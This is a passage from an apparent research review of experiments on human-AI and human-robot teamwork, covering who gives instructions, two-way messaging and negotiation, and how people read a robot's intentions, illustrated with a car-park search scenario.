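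In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their plan with the table, 79% insisted again, compared with half of those who had adapted. Some of this gap may reflect lasting differences between people, and the first task predicted the second only weakly. But participants' comments suggest they had also learned from the robot's behaviour. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." A robot that gives way to keep a person's trust may therefore be less able to lead later, even when it has important information.

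A person can keep some control over the table by refusing to give in, because the table can't turn unless both partners push the same way. The officer outside the car park can't stop a robot this way, because the robot can drive onto the east stairs without help.

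## Experiments on who gives the instructions

When partners can't talk, the one less willing to change plans often ends up leading. Even a narrow, one-way channel for instructions lets a team choose its leader beforehand. Researchers have had people lead machines, AI models lead other models, and machines assign work to people. In most of these experiments, the follower can't reply in words, but the leader can see at least some of what the follower does.

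### People leading machines

*Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (Suhr, Yan and colleagues, 2019) studied one-way instructions with a game called CerealBar. A leader and a follower walk around a virtual landscape collecting cards. They score a point for each set of three cards that all differ in colour, shape and number of symbols. The leader sees the whole landscape from above but gets fewer steps per turn than the follower, so the pair does better when the leader delegates. The leader types instructions in ordinary English, and the follower can't answer.

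Leaders played 109 games with an automated follower and 105 with a human one, without knowing in advance which they had. They averaged 6.2 points with automated followers and 12.7 with human ones.

The leaders also simplified their language for the machine. Their instructions averaged about 8.5 words, compared with 12.3 for human followers, and they used 578 different words rather than 1,037. Part of the drop in vocabulary is probably due to shorter games, since each completed set earned extra turns and leaders with human followers therefore wrote more. If all the words were equally likely, an instruction of average length could carry at most about 78 bits with the machine and 123 with a person. Leaders had the same text channel in both cases but used less of it with the machine because it understood language poorly.

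The automated follower did much better with a live leader than with a recorded one. Suhr and colleagues replayed old games between two people, keeping the leader's instructions and moves fixed, and put the automated follower in the human follower's place. It averaged 0.62 points, about 9% of the 6.66 points that came from repeating the original follower's moves. With live leaders, it reached 49% of a human follower's score. In a replay, one wrong move can make the later instructions impossible to carry out, but a live leader can see the mistake and correct it or fetch the card themselves. An officer who receives pictures a minute late is somewhere between these two situations.

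The 2019 follower got stuck behind objects and picked up cards that nobody had mentioned, and leaders found it frustrating. Language models now understand instructions far better, but people still adapt to them. In *Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens et al., 2025), people played a game in which two partners try to arrive at the same word. Players changed how they communicated when their partner was a language model, whether or not they knew it was one.

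A leader must also decide how much a single instruction should cover. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) varied this in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, where 24 students played the game Blocks World for Teams with a software agent. Each pair had to find coloured blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in a given order. The partners couldn't see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in. The agent never made a mistake, and it reported only that it had finished a task.

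At the lowest of four levels of autonomy, the person had to order every step, such as going to a room or picking up a block. The second level combined some of these steps. At the third, the person could tell the agent to find a red block, and the agent chose where to look. At the fourth, the person gave a single command at the start and the agent did the rest on its own.

A more autonomous agent took less effort to manage but was harder to understand and predict. At the fourth level, the agent blocked the person's way into rooms far more often than at any other level, and the two sometimes carried blocks of the same colour when the team needed only one. Most participants (63%) thought the team performed best at the third level, and only 17% chose the fourth. One participant liked the third level because the agent was "automatic, but still have control".

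The evidence that full autonomy slowed the team down is weak. Completion times did not differ significantly between the four autonomy levels (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that 83% of participants were not at their fastest with full autonomy, but 75% would be expected if all four levels were equally good. The agent spent much less time idle at the higher levels, yet the team did not finish significantly sooner. Fan-out, which counts how many robots a person can keep busy, may therefore overstate progress when the robots and the person share one task.

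Much of the trouble arose because the agent didn't communicate its choices. At the fourth level, it chose a colour without telling the person which one, though naming one of eight colours would take only 3 bits. Johnson and colleagues did not test an agent that sent such a message, so the study doesn't show how much one would help.

### AI models giving the instructions

*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI leaders in 20 experiments with 737 people. In *vibe coding*, someone describes the desired result in ordinary language and an AI model writes the code. In these experiments, the code drew a picture that was meant to match a reference image of an animal.

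In each round, an instructor looked at the reference image and the current drawing, then wrote an instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5 changed the code accordingly. A selector compared the new drawing with the previous one and kept the better match. Each drawing went through 15 rounds, and a separate group of people rated how closely the results resembled the reference images.

Ratings tended to rise from round to round when people filled both roles (r = 0.25, where 1 would be a perfectly steady rise) and to fall when GPT-5 filled both (r = −0.23). Human-led and AI-led drawings were rated about the same at first, but by the last rounds the human-led drawings were rated a full point higher. Individuals who worked through all the rounds alone did about as well, so this advantage did not come from pooling many people's ideas.

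GPT-5's instructions averaged about 755 words, compared with about 18 for people's. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the AI-led experiment with limits of 10, 20 and 30 words. Ratings still tended to fall (r = −0.20, −0.15 and −0.19, respectively), so length alone did not explain the decline.

People and GPT-5 also wrote different kinds of instructions. People mostly wrote what to change, using the same general words, such as "make" and "head", for every animal. GPT-5 described the target more, including details such as the fur, even under the word limits. An instruction that only describes the target leaves the coder to work out what is wrong with the drawing. An instructor with a word limit has to leave things out, and still needs to know which details matter.

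Hu and colleagues then separated the two roles.

| Who gave the instructions | Who chose which drawing to keep | Average rating in the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| People | People | 2.70 |
| GPT-5 | People | 2.27 |
| People | Nobody | 2.26 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |

Drawings scored highest when people gave the instructions and GPT-5 selected, although the lead over people doing both could be due to chance (p = 0.081). GPT-5 was the stricter selector, keeping 38% of the changes people asked for, while human selectors kept 66%. This strictness seems to have helped, since drawings with human instructions and no selector scored much lower. Human selectors improved the results when GPT-5 gave the instructions, but did not fully close the gap with human instructions.

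Teams did better when they divided the work by role than when they divided it by turn. In three further experiments, either a person or GPT-5 took both roles for a whole round, in random order. The final rating was 2.23 when people were in charge of 75% of the rounds, 2.02 when they were in charge of 50%, and 1.85 when they were in charge of 25%. None of these teams improved over time, so even occasional AI instructions seem to have undone the progress people made.

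The best division of roles might also suit a low-bandwidth connection. An 18-word instruction contains roughly 100 bits, at one bit per character. The pictures require far more data, and a human selector has to see two of them each round. If the machine selects, it has to send back only the drawing it keeps. The person still needs that drawing, because nobody in these experiments gave instructions without seeing the latest result.

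GPT-5 had the same reference image as the human instructors, so knowledge of the goal does not explain why people led better. The format in which GPT-5 received the drawings doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In the main experiments, it read each drawing's code instead of looking at the picture. When Hu and colleagues showed it only the picture, or the picture and the code together, the drawings still did not improve over the rounds and remained significantly worse than the human-led ones, by 0.59 and 1.25 points.

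But the result may depend on the model. Hu and colleagues ran most of the experiments with GPT-5 between November 2025 and February 2026. With Claude Opus 4.5 as instructor and selector, the drawings came within 0.45 points of the human-led ones. Gemini 3 Pro did only slightly better than GPT-5, and neither model improved its drawings over the rounds. Newer models have since replaced all three and could close the gap, since it varies so much between models. The task also favours people in one respect, because human judges decided which drawings looked right.

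### Letting an AI agent decide who moves

In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team succeeded as soon as either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn, and the agent chose which. It could move its own figure or give the turn to the person, with or without a recommended direction, which the person could ignore. The agent had a description of the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own figure.

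The team played 480 games. In some, the two figures started equally far from the target, and in others, one needed five moves and the other seven. The agent had to work out these distances from the maze.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | First move given to the person: agent closer | Routes equal | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
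| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Three of the four models involved the person mainly when the person had the shorter route. Command R, a 2024 model that was poor at solving mazes, gave the person the first move more often when the routes were equal than when the person was closer. Counting requests alone would make Command R look the most cooperative in the first two conditions. Li and colleagues argue that such counts are misleading unless researchers also measure what the agent can do alone, since an agent may involve a person because the person is better placed or because the agent is lost.

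All four human players were authors of the paper. Each played 120 games and knew what the study was about, so the teams' success rates may not hold for other people. Their teams with GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B reached the target in every game, while their teams with Command R reached it in 45% of games when the person was closer and in about 20% otherwise.

This objection applies less to the figures for first moves, because the agent chose before the person had done anything. But all four players used the same ten mazes, so each percentage in the table rests on only ten starting positions, each of which the agent faced four times.

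Whenever a model let the person move first, it recommended a direction, and it almost never offered a free choice later. This made sense in the game because the person was in a better position but could see nothing that the model couldn't. Garber and colleagues had proved that if one partner has all the other's information, it can make every decision without loss to the team. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether these models would leave a decision to someone with information they lacked, such as an officer who knew that the stairs might fall.

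### People handing over the schedule

People may prefer to let a machine assign the work when planning is tedious and the machine is good at it. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 24 people in a mock factory. Each participant worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch and assemble eight kits of Lego parts. The robot could fetch but not build, only one worker at a time could use each inspection station, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

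Every participant tried three ways of assigning the tasks. In all three, the robot's scheduling program set the order of the tasks.

| Who assigned the tasks | Planning time | Assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The person assigned all of them | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The person chose their own, and the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot assigned all of them | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

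Full robot control saved 347 seconds compared with full human control. Planning accounted for 285 of those seconds, so most of the gain came from not having to wait for a person to fill in a list. People planned only once under each arrangement and might have become faster with practice.

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to prefer sharing the decisions. One wrote that "planning for three agents was a headache for me". Others disagreed, including one who found something "soul-sucking" about taking the thinking away from workers. Some wanted the robot to assign the tasks but let people override it, which is closer to supervisory control than any of the three arrangements tested.

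People who chose their own tasks also gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them. They might have doubted the robot, been inexperienced with it, or wanted to stay busy, but the study can't separate these explanations.

A second experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader who worked at the robot's pace and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while the same program secretly produced the schedule. Participants felt more trust and mutual respect with the human co-leader than with the robot. How much authority a co-leader had affected participants' opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human. Letting the robot do the scheduling improved their opinion of it, perhaps because they had not expected it to plan well.

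These results apply to a particular kind of decision, in which the experimenters had already set the goal and the program had data on how long each worker took over each task. The main information that participants had and the program lacked was which tasks they enjoyed. An officer might gladly let software decide which robot searches which room but still want to choose which floor to search. Participants also gave up control for about 15 minutes at a time, which is very different from working under a scheduling program for years.

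People's opinion of an AI partner also depends on whether the person or the AI leads. Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of communication directionality and AI agent differences in human-AI interaction*, had 199 people play a cooperative game in which each player needed the other to interpret their actions correctly. The experiment varied who led, which AI agent took part, and whether people believed their partner was an AI. Earlier studies had found a bias against AI partners, and in this game that bias varied with who led and with the agent. Ratings of an AI as a follower are therefore weak evidence of how people will rate it as a leader.

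### When a mixed team beats its better member

Even with a good division of roles, a team may perform worse than its better member working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons.

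On average, the mixed teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever member was better alone. When people were better alone than the AI, the teams beat both members, with an average gain of 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They compare two tasks from a study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

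| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time with the birds and 88% with the reviews. A person who always knew which of the two was right could reach those figures. The bird teams got most of the way to 95%, but the review teams were less accurate than if they had accepted every suggestion. Giving people the final decision keeps them in control, but it improves accuracy only if they can tell good advice from bad.

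The kind of task mattered as well. Teams lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where they chose from a fixed set of options. On tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, they gained 0.19. The gain was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Only three of the experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

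The two experiments from 2026 add to that small group but do not settle the matter. In the drawing task, people who gave instructions while GPT-5 selected did not significantly outperform people in both roles, and all the teams relied on GPT-5 to write the code. In the maze, a person with a five-move route could save the agent two moves, while the agent could supply a map the person lacked. The team plausibly did better than either member would have alone, but Li and colleagues did not measure how people did alone.

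Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that one partner couldn't do without the other. The car park search is such a task, since the officer can't see inside and the robots don't know where the family was last seen. The average loss of 0.23 is therefore poor evidence that the officer and the robots should work separately. It applies better to a person reviewing an AI's answer to a question the AI could have answered alone.

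Later work has found that mixed groups can do better on some decision tasks, such as choosing from possible diagnoses. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI models alone, because the two made different mistakes that tended to cancel out.

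Explanations and confidence scores from the AI made no significant difference overall in the original analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, suggests a reason. Explanations were associated with better team performance in studies that told people whether their answers were right, and with worse performance in studies that did not. Other differences between the studies could explain this result. If feedback is the cause, a poor communication link also harms later decisions. An officer who accepts a robot's advice and then loses contact may never learn whether the advice was good, and will have no better basis for judging the next suggestion.

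## Experiments with two-way conversation and negotiation

In most of the experiments on who gives the instructions, the follower couldn't answer. If the follower can reply, the partners can ask questions, correct mistakes and object to a plan. But each reply takes time to write, and the other partner has to stop to read it.

### What people lose when they cannot see or answer each other

Clark and Krych (2004) measured the value of seeing a partner and of being able to answer one in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*. A director looked at a small Lego model and told a builder how to copy it. In 14 pairs the director could see the builder's hands and blocks, and in another 14 a low barrier hid them. Ten more directors recorded their instructions, and ten builders worked from the recordings a week later.

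| What the director could do | Time per model | Models with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Talk with the builder and see the blocks | 90 seconds | 4% |
| Talk with the builder | 194 seconds | 5% |
| Record instructions | 245 seconds for the builder alone | 39% |

The task took half as long when directors could see the blocks, but accuracy changed little. Builders often asked a question silently by holding a block over the place where they thought it belonged. Directors answered by carrying on or by changing their sentence midway. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

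Mistakes became common when the builder couldn't reply. Builders could rewind the tape, and directors could take as long as they liked before speaking, but neither made up for the builder being unable to ask questions. The instructions seem to have caused the mistakes, since the builder with the worst tape got all ten models wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave the same tape to someone else, that person got nine wrong.

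Pairs who couldn't share a view of the blocks compensated by talking more, using 450 words per model instead of 213. The extra 237 words come to about 1,200 bits, at five characters per word and one bit per character. Even a poor radio can carry that, while a single picture usually takes far more. Talking may therefore be a good substitute for pictures on a link with low bandwidth and little delay, if the team has time to take twice as long.

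Message delays would do more harm. One pair without a shared view needed seven turns of conversation to place a single block. If each message took five seconds to arrive, the six changes of speaker would add 30 seconds. At that rate, a model of six to eight blocks would take three to four minutes longer, roughly doubling the total time.

### Turning a sentence into a move

An AI agent needs some way to connect a sentence such as "put it near the green one" to the program that chooses its actions. Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, built a way to do this for a maze game based on the board game Gnomes at Night.

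Two players take turns moving a single piece across a nine-by-nine grid, one step at a time. Each player sees a different set of walls, and a wall blocks only the player who can see it. Only one of them can see the treasure they have to reach, so neither can plan the whole route alone.

The agent uses GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to sort each message into one of nine *flags*. Five of them stand for moves: up, down, left, right and staying put. The others are accept, reject, question and no message. A separate planner then uses the flag as follows:

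1. If the person rejects the agent's last suggestion, the planner records that the person can't make that move from that square.
2. If the person asks for a move that a wall blocks on the agent's side, the agent replies that there is a wall.
3. The planner simulates 100 ways the game could continue and picks the most promising move.
4. The agent tells the person which move it would like next, in the form "Can you move up?"

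If the person asks a question, GPT-3.5 writes the answer from the current state of the game.

Nine flags can carry at most 3.2 bits, so much of a message is lost. For example, "right and then down" becomes "right", which drops the second step. GPT-3.5 also made mistakes, choosing the same flag as the researchers 74% of the time on messages from games between two people. It did worse when asked to predict the next move directly, getting 53% right.

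A request for a legal move affects the agent's choice only when it breaks a tie. If the person asks the agent to go down but the planner rates going left more highly, the agent goes left without giving a reason. This protects the team when GPT-3.5 misreads a message, but it also limits human control, since people can be sure of deciding only their own moves. An officer who typed "go down" to a search robot would probably expect the request to have more influence.

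Chen and colleagues had 150 people each play five rounds with either the talking agent, a mute agent that used the same planner, or another person. Teams with the talking agent reached the treasure in fewer turns than teams with the mute agent in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was significant (p < 0.05). Teams with the talking agent usually took no more time, even though they had to stop and type. Pairs of people were still more efficient.

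In the fifth round, a long wall cut the human player off from the treasure. The partners had to agree on a route several steps ahead, but each flag could show only a single move. Pairs of people did far better than either kind of mixed team, and teams with the talking agent did no better than teams with the mute one.

The talking agent sent about 18 messages per round, while its partner sent about 9. In pairs of people, each player sent about 7. Most of the agent's messages were probably requests for the next move, because its program produces one whenever it has nothing else to send. When bandwidth is limited, one message describing the whole route could give a person the same guidance.

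### When messages get in the way

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, found no such benefit in a version of *Overcooked* where a person and an agent make burgers. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini and could write messages of up to ten words, while people had 11 buttons for messages such as "We need beef". Sixty-eight people took part, in four groups that differed in who could send messages. Everyone played with two versions of the agent, one of which kept notes on the person's habits and intentions.

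| Who could send messages | Average best score, agent without notes | Average best score, agent with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
| Only the person | 176 | 169 |
| Only the agent | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

Zhang and colleagues report that communication significantly affected the score, with silent teams doing best. Silent teams scored about 15 points more than teams with two-way messages, and a single burger earned between 15 and 25. Each group had only 16 to 18 people, and the scores are each person's best of three games, so it is uncertain how much messaging typically lowers the score.

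People mostly ignored the message system. The vast majority of those who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, and they said that sending them got in the way of cooking. Most people who could receive messages found it hard to pay attention to them and watched what the agent did instead. Some noticed that the agent's messages didn't match its actions, which would have given them another reason to stop reading. Those who read the messages said they helped avoid duplicate work.

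The effort of sending messages can't fully explain the lower scores, because people sent so few. Reading messages and deciding whether to read them could account for some of the loss. The agent's notes on its partner did not significantly change the score, although people felt that the version with notes understood them better.

### Is turn-taking the reason?

The results may conflict because players take turns in the maze but not in the kitchen. The piece in the maze stays where it is while someone types, but in the kitchen, orders expire and the beef catches fire in the meantime. Neither study varied the timing, though, and the two games also differ in other ways.

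| | Maze | Burger kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Players take turns | Both play at once, against the clock |
| What a partner can't see | Half the walls, and sometimes the treasure | Only the other's plans |
| How a person sends a message | Free text | 11 buttons |
| Effect of messages | Fewer turns | Lower scores |

The builders in Clark and Krych's experiment also worked and talked at the same time, and being able to reply helped them a great deal. So working in real time does not by itself make conversation harmful. But these builders could speak without putting down their blocks, and stopping to ask a question did no damage.

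What each partner can see is at least as good an explanation as timing. In the maze, a message can reveal a wall that the other player couldn't otherwise know about when planning a route. In the kitchen, both players see every pot and order, so a message can only reveal a plan, which the partner can often work out by watching. The car park combines the difficulties of both games, since the officer and the robots see different things and events continue while they type.

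Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by adding time pressure to the maze task or by hiding part of the kitchen from each cook. Until someone does, the kitchen result supports keeping messages rare when partners can see each other's work, but it is weak evidence against messaging when they can't.

### Splitting slow language from fast action

Even if a person has time to give an order, a language model may take too long to act on it. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) addressed this delay in another version of *Overcooked*, where players make about three moves per second. People could speak to the agent while they played, or pause the game and type.

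The Hierarchical Language Agent has three parts:

- The *Slow Mind*, which runs on GPT-3.5, works out what a command means, replies to the person and checks whether the agent has finished the job.
- The *Fast Mind*, a smaller language model, chooses the next task from a list of 21, such as chopping lettuce.
- The *Executor*, a set of hand-written scripts, turns the task into individual moves.

A command goes to the Slow Mind and the Fast Mind at the same time. Suppose the person has asked for some chopped tomatoes and then says "one more". The Fast Mind starts from those words alone, while the Slow Mind checks the earlier conversation to work out what the person wants one more of. Once the Slow Mind has the answer, the Fast Mind uses it in place of the original words.

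Liu and colleagues compared the full agent with versions that each lacked one of its parts. Sixty people, 15 in each of four kitchens, then played with three of the agents.

| Agent | Time from command to choice of task | Time to choose a move | Average score across the four kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the Fast Mind | 4.16 seconds | 0.61 seconds | 69 |
| Without the Slow Mind | 2.30 seconds | 0.28 seconds | 81 |
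| Full agent | 1.07 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 116 |

An agent making three moves per second has about a third of a second for each one. The agent without the Fast Mind took nearly twice that on average, and it often let food burn. The agent without the Slow Mind was quick enough but misunderstood more. It carried out only 3 of 10 ambiguous commands such as "chop one more", compared with 7 for the full agent. In a separate test, it kept making a soup that someone had asked for once, because it couldn't tell that the job was done.

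Ferrell and Sheridan proposed the same division of work for remotely operated robot arms, keeping the fast control loop away from the delay. Here the delay comes from the model's computation, so a better radio wouldn't remove it. An officer waiting for an answer can't easily tell computation delay from communication delay, and either can make a command arrive too late to matter.

The study shows that a slow reply can cancel out any benefit from the conversation. It doesn't show that conversation itself raised the scores, because nobody played with an agent that couldn't converse. The models are also several generations old, so the exact times are a poor guide to what an agent would need today.

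Zhang and colleagues used a similar split in their burger kitchen. Fixed rules controlled the agent from moment to moment, and a language model revised the agent's priorities every 25 game steps. They also attached a condition to each new instruction, such as putting out a fire only if something is still burning. An officer with a delayed link could do the same. The order "search the ramp if no other robot has reached it" still makes sense if it arrives ten seconds late, but without the condition it may not.

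### A synthetic pilot on a text link

The kitchen and maze experiments last minutes and involve two partners. In a longer series of studies with people recruited around Arizona State University, a crew of three flew a simulated drone through 40-minute missions. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes three of these experiments, which led up to replacing the pilot with a computer model.

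The navigator plans the route and passes on limits for speed and altitude. The pilot flies the drone. The photographer needs a particular speed and altitude for each picture, agrees on these with the pilot, and afterwards tells the others whether the picture was good. No one has all the information, so the crew has to communicate to do the job.

The first experiment compared ten crews using voice with ten using text. Recipients opened texts an average of 10.5 seconds after they were sent, although the network was fast. Voice crews scored somewhat higher on every mission, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Among the text crews, those with shorter delays tended to score better. Reading messages promptly may have helped, or the better crews may have had more time to read.

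The second experiment tested what people expect of a machine. The pilot was a person in all 20 crews, but the researchers told half of the crews that it was synthetic. Members of those crews made 696 suggestions to each other, mostly from the navigator and the photographer, compared with 511 in the other crews. Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign that people feel a greater need to control a machine, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.45). There is stronger evidence that people liked the supposed machine, because they rated it a better team member than the other crews rated their pilot (p = 0.003). They did so even though 90% of them later said they had suspected it was human, a figure that may be too high because the question was leading.

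### Offering information or waiting for a request

Cooke and colleagues distinguish *pushing* information (sending it before anyone asks) from *pulling* it (asking for it). As the crews in the second experiment gained practice, they pushed more updates about their own status. Their questions about each other's status fell from 12.5 to 8.3 per mission, although this drop was less certain (p = 0.10).

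When messages are delayed, it matters more whether teammates ask for information or send it unasked. If the photographer has to ask for the altitude and each text is read 10.5 seconds after it is sent, the answer takes 21 seconds. If the pilot sends the altitude without being asked, it takes 10.5 seconds and one message instead of two. But the pilot has to know what the photographer will need, and every wrong guess gives the photographer a useless message to read.

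The third experiment used 30 crews with three kinds of pilot. One was the synthetic pilot, a large computer model of human thinking with a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Another was a person new to the task, and the third was a trained experimenter who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right moment.

| Pilot | Average team score | Change over the missions |
|---|---|---|
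| Trained experimenter | 398 | Improved |
| Synthetic pilot | 293 | Got worse |
| Untrained person | 249 | No significant change |

Crews with the synthetic pilot scored about as well as crews with an untrained person, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). But they handled each target less efficiently, and they asked for information more often than they volunteered it. A team can apparently reach an average score with a partner that flies well enough but doesn't anticipate what others need.

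The experimenter's crews may have succeeded because of well-timed messages, good flying or both. The comparison can't separate the two because the experimenter was also an expert at the task. In addition, technical trouble made the synthetic pilot stop responding to its crew in four missions, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

The synthetic pilot also couldn't understand the full range of ordinary messages, so the researchers gave its human partners a template to follow. A current language model wouldn't need one, but it could still ask for information at the wrong time or fail to offer it. A template may even help on a low-bandwidth link, because it keeps messages short and leaves less room for misunderstanding.

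### Negotiating plans and roles

The photographer and the pilot both want a good picture, but they still have to negotiate. The photographer knows which altitude suits the camera, while the pilot has to stay within the navigator's limits. For example, the photographer might ask for 2,000 feet when the minimum is 2,500. If the pilot can answer only "no", the photographer has to guess which altitudes are allowed, whereas "no lower than 2,500" lets the photographer change the camera settings and take the picture.

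The maze agent can do a simple version of this. When a person asks for an impossible move, it mentions the wall, and the person can plan around it. But it can't offer a trade, such as "I'll go left if you then go up twice", because no flag stands for a sequence of moves. Its partners can therefore negotiate only the next step, which fits its failure in the fifth round.

Partners who hold the same object can also negotiate who leads without words. In 2012, Alexander Mörtl and colleagues had people carry a large load with a robot. In one version, the robot always took the same share of the effort. In two others, it took a larger or smaller share depending on whether the person's pushes and pulls agreed with its own. The versions with changing shares performed better on objective measures, but people did not rank the three versions in the same order when giving their opinions.

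Touch works well for negotiation because both partners feel a push immediately, and neither has to stop working to send it. The same signal would be risky over the officer's radio, since Sheridan found that delayed force feedback can make a remote arm unstable. A push also shows only that a partner disagrees, so the other has to guess whether the reason is a blocked doorway or a tired arm.

### Talking when interests differ

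Negotiation is harder when partners want different things, because each has a reason to mislead the other. In Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, seven players make alliances in private messages and then reveal their moves all at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

Researchers at Meta built Cicero, an agent that could play the full game, including the messages. Like the maze agent, it kept language and planning apart. A planner chose Cicero's moves and predicted the other players' moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In 2022, Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

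That score doesn't measure how much the talking helped, because an agent can win at Diplomacy through good moves alone. In a 2024 study, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, and looked at the messages as well as the results. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but had difficulty persuading and deceiving them, so its success seems to have come mainly from strategy. Liu and colleagues point out that Diplomacy is played in turns, so Cicero didn't need to answer as fast as a cook or a pilot.

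A simpler game makes the effect of talk easier to measure. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earns 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 37.

A player who defects against a cooperative partner gains 7 points in that round. The game has an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so a player can expect four more rounds on average. If the partner then refuses to cooperate again, the defector earns 13 points less in each of those rounds, an average loss of 52. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile for a player who expects the partner to cooperate and to punish defection. Mutual defection is also stable, because cooperating alone earns nothing. Messages don't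 bind the players or change the payoffs, but they can help the players settle on mutual cooperation.

Most participants played against GPT-5.2 and knew that it was an AI. The others played against another person.

| Partner | When they could chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Never | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
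| Another person | Before every round | About 77% |

The first conversation provided almost all of the benefit. Anwar and Georgalos suggest this is because GPT-5.2 was so predictable. It cooperated at the start of about 90% of games or more, whether or not it could chat, and it rarely defected first. Without chat, people cooperated in only 50% to 65% of opening rounds, and it was nearly always they who ended cooperation. Much of the benefit may have come from people learning that their partner already intended to cooperate.

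In principle that takes one bit, but the experiment didn't test such a short message. A single conversation could last three minutes and contain several messages from each side. The researchers also ran the games without chat at a different university from the other games against GPT-5.2. They don't expect this to matter, and it is unlikely to explain a difference of 35 percentage points.

Players nearly always kept an agreement to cooperate as long as their partner kept it too, but they carried out only half of their threats to punish a partner who defected. People also seemed more willing to cooperate with GPT-5.2 whatever it did, whereas they tended to copy another person's last move. This second finding is less certain because GPT-5.2 rarely defected, so there were few chances to see how people would respond.

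The result supports talking before the link gets worse, provided that the partners can predict each other afterwards. It may not apply to a job where the situation keeps changing, because the prisoner's dilemma has the same two choices and the same scores in every round. Both players also see what the other did. The officer and the robots could agree on a search plan at the entrance, but that plan wouldn't cover a staircase that collapses ten minutes later.

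## Experiments on how people read an AI agent's intentions

When an agreed plan no longer fits the situation, the officer has to work out what each robot intends from its movements, signals and reports. Researchers test how well people do this by showing them part of an action and asking what comes next, or by having an agent recommend plans that are sometimes wrong.

### Legible and predictable motion

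*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. Legible motion reveals the goal early, while predictable motion matches what someone who already knows the goal expects. The longer journal version, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), compares them to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, which is predictable, but write a note for someone else more carefully to make it legible.

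Both definitions use a cost *C*, which stands for whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. For a complete path ξ,

predictability = exp(−*C*[ξ]),

so a path becomes exponentially less predictable as its cost rises.

For legibility, the observer has seen the robot move from its start *S* to a point *Q* and compares the possible goals. The probability of a goal *G* is proportional to

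*P*(*G*) × exp(−(*C*[*S*→*Q*] + *V*(*Q*, *G*) − *V*(*S*, *G*))),

where *P*(*G*) is its probability beforehand and *V* is the lowest cost of getting from a point to the goal. The part in the inner brackets is the detour the robot would have made if *G* were its goal. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ *P*(true goal | path up to *t*) (*T* − *t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*.

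*T* is the time the movement takes, so the weight *T* − *t* makes early moments count most.

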